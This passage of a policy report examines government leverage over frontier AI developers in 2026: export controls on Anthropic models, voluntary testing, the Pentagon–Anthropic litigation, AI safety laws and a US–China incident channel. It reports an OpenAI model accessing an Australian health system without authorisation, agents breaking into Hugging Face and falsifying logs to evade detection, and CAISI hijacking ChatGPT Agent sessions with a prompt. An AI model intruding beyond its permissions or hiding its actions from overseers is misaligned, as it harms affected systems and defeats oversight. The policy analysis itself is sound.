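Two exclusions protect much of ordinary science from these controls. The first, in section 734.7 of the regulations, covers published technology and software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might have relied on this exclusion, since Fable 5 was already in wide use. The argument seems weak to the extent that the order concerned the model's weights, because the public could use Fable 5 but not obtain a copy. It would be much stronger for a developer that had posted its weights online.

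The second exclusion, in section 734.8, covers technology and software that arise from fundamental research. The regulations define this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The researchers can work for a company or a university. They must be free to publish, although a sponsor may check a draft to make sure it does not accidentally reveal the sponsor's secrets.

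This exclusion covers what the research produces, but generally not the equipment, software or confidential information that the researchers started with. In AI safety, a paper about a model can therefore be free of controls even if the model itself is controlled.

### A safety team in San Francisco and London

Suppose a research institute wants to know whether a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. The team members in San Francisco are Americans and a Chinese national without a green card, and those in London are British. The model's developer has agreed to help, and the team plans to publish.

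The simplest version of the study uses only prompts. Under the department's earlier opinions, remote use is not an export, so nobody on the team needs a licence for it. Team members can discuss the results with one another because the work is fundamental research, and anyone may read the paper once it is published.

A deeper study might examine the model's weights. Suppose they are on the control list and need a licence for China but not for Britain. The developer could then send them to London without a licence, although this would count as an export. Showing them to the Chinese researcher in San Francisco would be a deemed export to China and would need a licence. If she moved to the London office, showing them to her there would normally be a deemed re-export. Without a licence, her colleagues could still run the experiments and share the findings with her, if the findings left out the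 weights and any confidential details of how the developer had trained the model.

Suppose that the model is Fable 5 and the study began on 9 June. From 12 June, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the Chinese researcher or anyone in London send prompts. The letter did not forbid the Americans in San Francisco to continue, but they also lost access when Anthropic shut the model down. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that "You cannot geofence a foreign-born engineer sitting in your San Francisco office," but a better way of checking users might have let the Americans keep access. Their Chinese colleague would still have lost it.

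The team could probably still have published its findings from the first three days, because the order restricted the models but not papers about them. Its lawyers might have asked it to leave out working exploit code.

The letter of 26 June would have helped the institute only if it was on the approved list of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A team inside Anthropic would have fared better, since its foreign members could return to Mythos 5. Everyone else had to wait until July. The order would also have affected foreign governments. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and under the letter's terms Anthropic would have needed a licence to let it continue.

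### How this differs from declassification

In 1958, the United States declassified fusion research that it had funded and kept secret. The June order restricted models that Anthropic had built with private money and was already selling. A closer precedent is the Atomic Energy Commission's attempt in the 1960s to control private centrifuge research. The Commission hesitated for years over its authority, but the Commerce Department acted three days after Anthropic released the models.

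Withdrawing the order was less final than declassification. No later American government could take back what foreign physicists had learned at Geneva. Access to a model depends on the developer's computers, so a government can interrupt it partway through an experiment. In his last letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

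### Forbidding a company to share, and making it share

The June events support the view that a government can more easily forbid a company to share its technology than force it to. Lutnick stopped all foreign use of two models with one letter. Export law gave him no similar way to order Anthropic to show a model to a competitor or a foreign laboratory. Even permitting an export normally takes longer than forbidding one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that is-informed letters do not need their formal approval.

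A government's power to forbid can still help it obtain cooperation. By 30 June Anthropic had promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, set up teams to work on the government's research priorities, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. It had also begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could find it.

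It is hard to know how much of this resulted from the order. Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years and described some of the promises as a continuation of that work. It also gave no figures for staff or computing power.

The threat of a new order may not cover the research. According to Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, Lutnick's letter listed three commitments: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic promised people and computers for joint research in its own announcement. The full terms remain undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would face any consequence for cutting the research budget.

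Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they declined to follow the voluntary process in the President's executive order of 2 June. BIS could put the same pressure on any developer with foreign customers or staff, which includes all the leading ones. But using it often would damage the companies the government hoped to enlist, and foreign partners would hesitate to build a research programme on models they might suddenly lose access to. A court might also decide that BIS never had the power to issue such an order.

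### Licences for joint research

If the department requires licences for access to models, it could use them to protect research. It could start from the letter of 26 June, which approved whole organisations along with their foreign employees instead of making each employee apply. A licence for a joint safety study could likewise name the institutes, the model and the purpose. It could require the weights to stay on the developer's computers and allow visiting researchers to run agreed tests there.

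Such a licence would need a fixed term. Lutnick kept the right to change the approved list "at any time", which may suit an emergency but not a two-year study. The department should also be careful about asking to approve papers before publication. If the researchers accepted that condition, their results might no longer count as fundamental research, and they could need further licences to discuss them with foreign colleagues.

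A public rule would be better than a series of private letters. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could use a temporary export category for new technologies to define which models concern it. The same rule could exempt safety tests by approved institutes in named countries, so developers would know in advance whom they could invite to test their models.

A rival government would have particular reason to want the licences early, since American export controls once blocked a seismic station near Moscow that both governments had already accepted. Before signing an agreement for a joint study, Beijing could reasonably ask Washington to issue the licences for it.

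## Testing agreements, safety laws and proposals for state partnership

Export controls let the Commerce Department block foreigners' access to Fable 5. But governments that want to examine or use a company's models have mostly asked for access, as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute do, or used their leverage as customers. The European Union, California and New York have passed safety laws. Some researchers want governments to build frontier AI themselves, either alone or in partnership with companies.

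### What government testers receive

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give CAISI access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it on ways to measure and reduce the models' risks. CAISI's tests focus on national security, particularly cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm DWT (2026). The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have since joined. The Commerce Department announced the three new partners on a web page but soon took it down, perhaps because officials were still arguing about the government's role.

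Early access lets testers find flaws before attackers do. In 2025 CAISI's researchers found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The researchers could take over a user's session about half the time by combining these weaknesses with a prompt that hijacked the model. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on voluntary access. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British institute's policy, set out in February 2024, is to publish selected results, omit information that is proprietary or sensitive for national security, and keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. The institute is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe.

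CAISI has more freedom when anyone can download a model's weights. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without needing the company's permission. The public may therefore learn more from CAISI about the weaknesses of open Chinese models than about those of closed American ones.

The promise of joint research in the 2024 agreements matters more for a shared safety agenda than the tests do. Companies evidently accept a government laboratory as a research partner when it has knowledge of weapons that they lack. But each company deals with CAISI separately, so a method that CAISI develops with one may not reach the others. The agreements are also voluntary, so any company can stop cooperating.

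### Thirty days before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 tried to set up a more regular process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government can help choose.

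The 30 days are counted back from the release to those partners, not to the general public, so officials might see a model well before ordinary customers do. However, 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply with the framework. The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. Agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but do not have to publish anything. Because the tests are classified, outsiders may never learn where the threshold lies.

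The order sets no penalty for companies that stay out, and its relevant section cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing of new models. In practice, companies may feel they have less choice. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believe the government now expects early access. Lutnick's export letter to Anthropic, ten days after the order, probably strengthened that belief.

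A less noticed part of the order comes closer to shared research. It directed agencies to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Competitors have good reason to cooperate on this because they all run software that attackers could exploit. The clearinghouse does not cover methods for training models to behave well, which companies have less reason to share with one another.

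### The Pentagon as a customer

A government that buys a company's products can attach conditions to the purchase. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms barred the use of Anthropic's model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department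 switch suppliers.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

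The agreement gave the Pentagon little power over Anthropic because its full value was less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in an average week in the first half of 2026. The ban on contractors was a much greater threat, but Anthropic still did not give in. It presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

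Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no sign that Anthropic would. She pointed out that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security days before he called it a threat. She concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it.

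On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled two to one against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that this person need not have a bad motive. Anthropic had shown that it could not access Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. The majority replied that the company shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using old versions.

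The two rulings are legally compatible. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished Judge Lin's reasoning instead of rejecting it. Their findings about why officials acted are harder to reconcile. Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals court found that they acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

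For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and keep contractors from using it in their work for the department. The appeals court's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The case was still open in November, and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

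The Pentagon's purchasing power led Anthropic to give up most of its restrictions, and Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. But the threat of exclusion could not make Anthropic sell on terms it rejected, and neither court ordered it to. Judge Lin accepted that the department was free to choose its supplier, so a government could presumably make participation in a shared safety programme a condition of its AI contracts. Companies with large government sales would probably agree, but others could refuse.

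A buyer also uses this power for its own purposes. The Pentagon used it to remove limits that Anthropic thought necessary for safety, much as American officials once used export controls to keep encryption weak. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

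A law can bind companies that do not want a government contract. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information about their models to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

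Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, test the models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

If the developer's documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or have independent experts evaluate it. It can request access to the model through an interface or to its source code, and it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% of revenue in 2024 would have been more than $10 billion. The Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026, so there is little evidence of how firmly it will enforce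 them.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that gives developers one way to show they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act still binds developers who do not sign. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework, send the Commission a report on each model with systemic risk, and in most cases have independent outsiders test the model. They must also give suitable outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version.

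Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Google warned, however, that the Act and the code might slow AI development in Europe, and it objected to any requirement that exposed trade secrets or departed from EU copyright law. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

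The introduction to the safety chapter mentions the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but the chapter's commitments do not require companies to do research together. Companies send their reports to the Commission, not to competitors.

### The California and New York laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws place their main duties on companies that can easily afford to comply.

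| Law | Developers with the main safety duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Those with a model above 10²⁶ calculations and revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
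| New York | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

In California, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. The report must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require developers to use any. Developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public may never see these summaries. New York also requires large developers to publish their safety plans and creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

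California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a voluntary promise is legally binding, but only as long as the company keeps it in the framework. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped its promise to pause, so a similar change would probably be legal in California.

The California law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators among those recipients, which would matter to employees in the same position as the three OpenAI dismissed in October.

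California's law does a little more for research than New York's. It set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support research on safe AI. The state legislature would have to pay for the cluster, and AI companies do not have to contribute computers or staff.

All three laws require disclosure, and the European one also requires testing and sometimes access, but none requires joint research. The state laws may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

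Legislators could require more, as they have in the chemicals industry. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, companies that register the same substance must share the results of animal tests and divide the cost fairly. A company that refuses to share a study it owns cannot complete its own registration until it does. A similar law for AI could require every developer in the market to share the designs of its safety tests before releasing a model.

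It would work less well for open-ended research. A regulator can check whether a company has handed over an existing test, but would struggle to tell whether the company had put its best scientists on a new problem.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, is the strongest American law for making a company supply something. It lets the President require a company to accept orders that promote the national defence and fill them ahead of others. The government pays for what it orders. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

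The government could fairly easily obtain computing time this way, because cloud companies already sell it and could be ordered to serve a safety institute before commercial customers. An unrestricted Claude would be harder to obtain, because Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell Claude without the two restrictions. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract, since Judge Lin found that the restrictions were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Hegseth did not use the Act, so no court has ruled on these arguments.

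The Act also gives the government power to collect information. President Biden used that power in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report their safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Section 708 of the Act may be more useful for shared research. It lets companies make voluntary agreements, under government supervision, to deal with threats to the national defence, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. AI developers could perhaps use it to study AI-assisted cyberattacks together, though any company could refuse to join. It might also provide part of the waiver that Amodei asked for in September, but the Attorney General would first have to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition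 would work.

### Gradual state control

The Cairo Review does not expect Washington to seize a frontier developer soon. It describes a gradual increase in control:

- **Visibility.** Developers report on their models, computing clusters and incidents, and the government tests the models. This has already begun.
- **Conditional permission.** Officials gain a say over risky deployments, over who may use a model, and over whether a developer may release its weights.
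- **Operational integration.** Developers do some of their work in secret for the military and intelligence agencies, and the government directs part of their capacity.

Outright nationalisation would become a serious option only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred. The US government might move faster if a model crossed a widely recognised danger threshold, officials learned of a major advance too late, the armed forces came to depend on frontier models, or China made a breakthrough.

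This account fits the events of 2026 well and also explains why a government might prefer partial control. A takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and the constitution, whereas the defence industry already combines private ownership with security clearances and government priority in a crisis. Trump has shown interest in public stakes in leading AI developers, and his administration has taken one in the chipmaker Intel. A minority stake would give the government votes and perhaps information, but the directors would still run the company.

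If Washington often interferes with releases, American companies may lose foreign customers to open models, especially Chinese ones, that Washington cannot switch off. Beijing, which the article predicts will steer its private developers without taking them over, might also conclude that American laboratories are part of a military project.

The third stage would change the prospects for scientific cooperation most. If developers did secret work for the government, officials could declassify the results and offer them to a rival, as they did with fusion research. But officials would also want to keep more results from that rival, and safety research on a secret military model would be among the last they released.

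### An allied public-private project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives governments a much larger role in its fourth proposal, a US-led partnership. Companies and the governments of the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in highly secure facilities. They would begin with a pilot project, increase investment if it went well, and eventually bring the remaining frontier projects into the partnership. They would seek agreements with adversaries last.

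Belfield argues that such a project could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than one run by a technology giant or a single state. Several governments would share control, and each could object if another wanted to misuse the models. Security is a reasonable concern, since in 2024 no developer met the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Governments have more experience than companies in protecting secrets from foreign spies.

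Governments that helped run the laboratories could also assign scientists to a joint study with a foreign partner, as they did in the Cold War.

Cost is a weaker argument for state partnership than it looked when Belfield wrote. He expected that by 2030 a frontier training run might need a data centre with tens of millions of chips, the output of one of the largest nuclear power plants, and a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Almost no company could afford this, but the largest already plan to spend on that scale, so the companies that matter most do not need public money. Governments would have to offer them something else or compel them to take part.

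The main incentive to join Belfield's proposed system is access to advanced chips, which governments could withhold from developers outside it. This assumes that frontier models will continue to need enormous, visible concentrations of chips. He acknowledges that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced that need or if developers learned to spread training over many smaller sites.

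Many researchers might leave a project that restricted publication, required security clearances or paid less than a private company. A single project would give great power to whoever controlled it, and if allied governments made decisions by vote, most of the world would have no say. China would have obvious reasons to race against it. Comsat was a private company committed to an international alliance, but even with far less at stake, that alliance did not bring in the Soviet Union.

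### A partnership without the superpowers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers", build frontier models together without the United States or China. A country that buys American or Chinese models risks losing access to them, and one that avoids them risks falling behind. No bridge power can easily afford its own frontier programme, but the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people use it, so a group of countries could train one and share it.

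The blueprint's figures show how far the group would have to go. The United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. The EU plans five "Gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips, which would be a large improvement if they open on time. It has committed more than €20 billion to its computing projects. But the blueprint projects that by 2028 a single leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion in 2025, and a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion.

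Abecassis and colleagues respond that the partnership need not match American spending. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral built models that came fairly close to the frontier at much lower cost. The partnership could concentrate on reliable models for industries that cannot tolerate mistakes, which might also make it a good place for safety research. But its richer competitors can also adopt any cheap methods that work.

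The blueprint observes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This overstates how many the partnership could recruit. A Canadian who has spent twenty years in California counts towards the 87, as does a widely cited professor who has never trained a large model. The partnership would need to offer high salaries and enough computing power to persuade people to move.

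A simpler alternative is to use open models that other developers release. The blueprint is inconsistent about how far these trail the best closed models, giving more than six months in one place and about three months for some abilities in another. If the true gap is three months, many governments would find it hard to justify spending billions to close it. The better argument for the partnership is that Washington or Beijing might stop the release of open models once they become dangerous enough.

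Supporters compare the project with CERN, the European physics laboratory, and with the aircraft maker Airbus. CERN publishes its results and works with scientists from around the world, while Airbus competes for sales and guards its designs. A partnership that had to earn money and protect its members' security would probably become more like Airbus than CERN.

It would also add another competitor to the race, and its members would still depend on chips from American companies, which Washington could restrict. In return, they would have a frontier laboratory of their own and could commit its scientists to joint safety research, even with China, though they would gain no such power over OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

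## The United States–China dialogue of 2026

A partnership of mid-sized countries could promise China the help of its members' scientists, but American and Chinese companies would still build most of the leading models. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they did not promise any joint research. Even a warning depends on companies, because a developer will often be the first to learn that its model has done something dangerous.

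### What the two governments agreed

The dialogue grew out of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. China announced afterwards that the two countries would hold talks on AI, but the United States at first issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments feared terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI.

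The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, doubted that the talks would happen if China were leading in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected the United States to write its own practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, notes that China's state news agency said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out American export controls on chips and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept.

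Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements both governments published afterwards. Both said they had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", which would next meet by or in November, and would create a channel for incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, and the Chinese State Council called it AI. The difference in terms will probably do no harm as long as both mean the same thing, but it could cause trouble if American officials came to think the channel covered only the most advanced models and Chinese officials thought it covered all of them.

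The two statements have much less force than a treaty. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before releasing them and how they keep people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

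Testing is a subject of safety research, so this went further than the September statements. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing. The US government could easily describe its own testing methods to Chinese officials. Sharing what CAISI has learned about particular models would be harder, because CAISI examines them under voluntary agreements and a company that felt betrayed could withdraw.

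Other American policies made the talks harder. Days before the leaders met, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in the field, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Commerce Department also introduced new controls on advanced chips, including remote access to them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw these controls as a test of how long the two countries' better relations could last.

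Keeping chips out of the AI talks has let the talks continue through these disputes. It also means Washington is not offering chips in return for safety promises. The United States already licenses some sales, including Nvidia's H200, but a larger offer would be controversial in Washington because the chips would help China catch up.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi called for closer coordination between the two governments. According to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, he said communication between the two governments' teams should keep pace with relations between the leaders, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a more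 stable relationship. Xi was speaking about the relationship as a whole, not specifically about AI.

Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he added that "we have to be careful". His objection leaves room for a channel between two governments but seems to exclude a treaty with international inspectors, at least while he is president.

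Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement in November 2024, to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). The new understanding covers much more but would be easier to deny or reinterpret. Its advantage over a promise about research is that each president can give orders to his own armed forces without any company's consent.

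Ng reports that Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### An incident notice, step by step

The incident channel was not operating by mid-November, and senior officials were still contacting each other directly, VOA reported, citing Reuters. The governments also had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert.

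Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about incidents. He also thought the channel would need its own technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions.

An incident in Australia shows how long it can take to detect and report a breach. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The company reportedly learned of the breach only in August and reported it on 10 September.

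If the same model had entered a health database in China, the first delay would have been detection, which took more than a month in the Australian case. The model may also make an incident harder to notice. When nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's August report on the attack, the company identified its own agents as the likely culprits on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

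The company would then have had to tell the US government. In the Australian case, at least ten and perhaps as many as forty days passed between discovery and report. No federal law set a deadline. California's 15-day deadline applies only to reports to the state, and a break-in that harmed nobody might not count as a serious incident. Since October, Trump's task force has told companies to report incidents, but it has no statute behind it that would punish a company for not reporting.

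Officials in Washington would then have had to decide whether to warn Beijing, and analysts disagree about what should trigger a warning. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other online resource in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Washington would have reported the imagined Chinese breach under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's.

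A low threshold would produce more warnings and give both sides practice in handling them. It would also expose more sensitive information, because a useful warning explains how the model got in, which could reveal the model's abilities and a weakness in somebody's software. Intelligence agencies might prefer not to disclose a weakness they could exploit themselves. Triolo says how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

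Finally, Beijing would have had to believe the message. According to The Cairo Review, news reports in June suggested that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. Chinese officials who had read those reports might doubt that an American model had entered a government database by accident. EconoTimes cites a similar concern from Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond. A prompt warning would be more convincing than one that arrived after the Chinese had discovered the intrusion themselves.

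The channel that Trump and Xi announced covers only the last step, in which one government informs the other. Congress could get companies to report to the US government sooner by setting a deadline and a penalty for missing it. Detection would remain a technical problem, and a law might make it less likely if companies decided that it was safer not to look closely.

China might also be unable to warn of some attacks, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run the models on their own computers. If a criminal in a third country used one of these models to attack an American hospital, the developer might learn of the attack only from the news. In that case, the Chinese government would have no warning to send, even if it ordered the company to report everything it knew.

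### How Beijing steers its developers

According to the Cairo Review, the common assumption that China could commit its companies with a single order is partly true but mostly misleading.

The Chinese government has more ways to influence a private developer than the US government does. It can review the developer's cybersecurity, regulate its use of data and require it to register its models. It can also decide who gets state-backed computing power, buy from companies that cooperate, and push developers into partnerships with state-owned enterprises. The Communist Party has its own channels into companies, and officials can give informal guidance that executives would be unwise to ignore. The article calls this combination "state steering". Because these tools already work fairly well, the Chinese government has little need to take over a company.

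Direct command might also damage the companies the government wants to use. China's best AI developers depend on paying customers, contact with researchers around the world, the freedom to try ideas that may fail, and talented engineers who could work elsewhere. If officials began to direct a laboratory's daily work, its best researchers might leave and the rest might spend their time writing reports for ministries. The laboratory could then fall behind even with plenty of state computing power. Chinese policymakers show some awareness of this risk in policy documents that stress attracting talent, improving pay and supporting private companies.

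According to the article, Beijing would probably consider harsher control only in unusual circumstances, such as a leading developer resisting state guidance on military or security matters, a major safety incident, a confrontation over Taiwan, or evidence that an American laboratory has crossed a dangerous threshold. Even then, the article predicts that the government would start with tighter licensing, compulsory access to models and direct instructions before seizing a company.

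This argument is plausible, but it rests on incentives and policy documents, not on an example of an AI laboratory that the state has ruined. It also concerns heavy, lasting control, whereas an order to send five researchers to a joint study with Americans would hardly drive away a company's best engineers. Beijing could probably make its developers report incidents, submit models for testing and attend meetings, and do so faster than Washington could.

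China's greater power over companies helps most with duties that an official can check. The Chinese government, like an American regulator, would have much more trouble promising good research, because a company could comply by sending its least useful people.

Even in China, some safety rules have started as voluntary commitments. Bucknall and colleagues mention a set from a think tank under China's industry ministry, which several leading Chinese developers signed. Beijing may have the power to impose such rules and have chosen to leave young companies alone, but an American negotiator could not treat the commitments as government orders.

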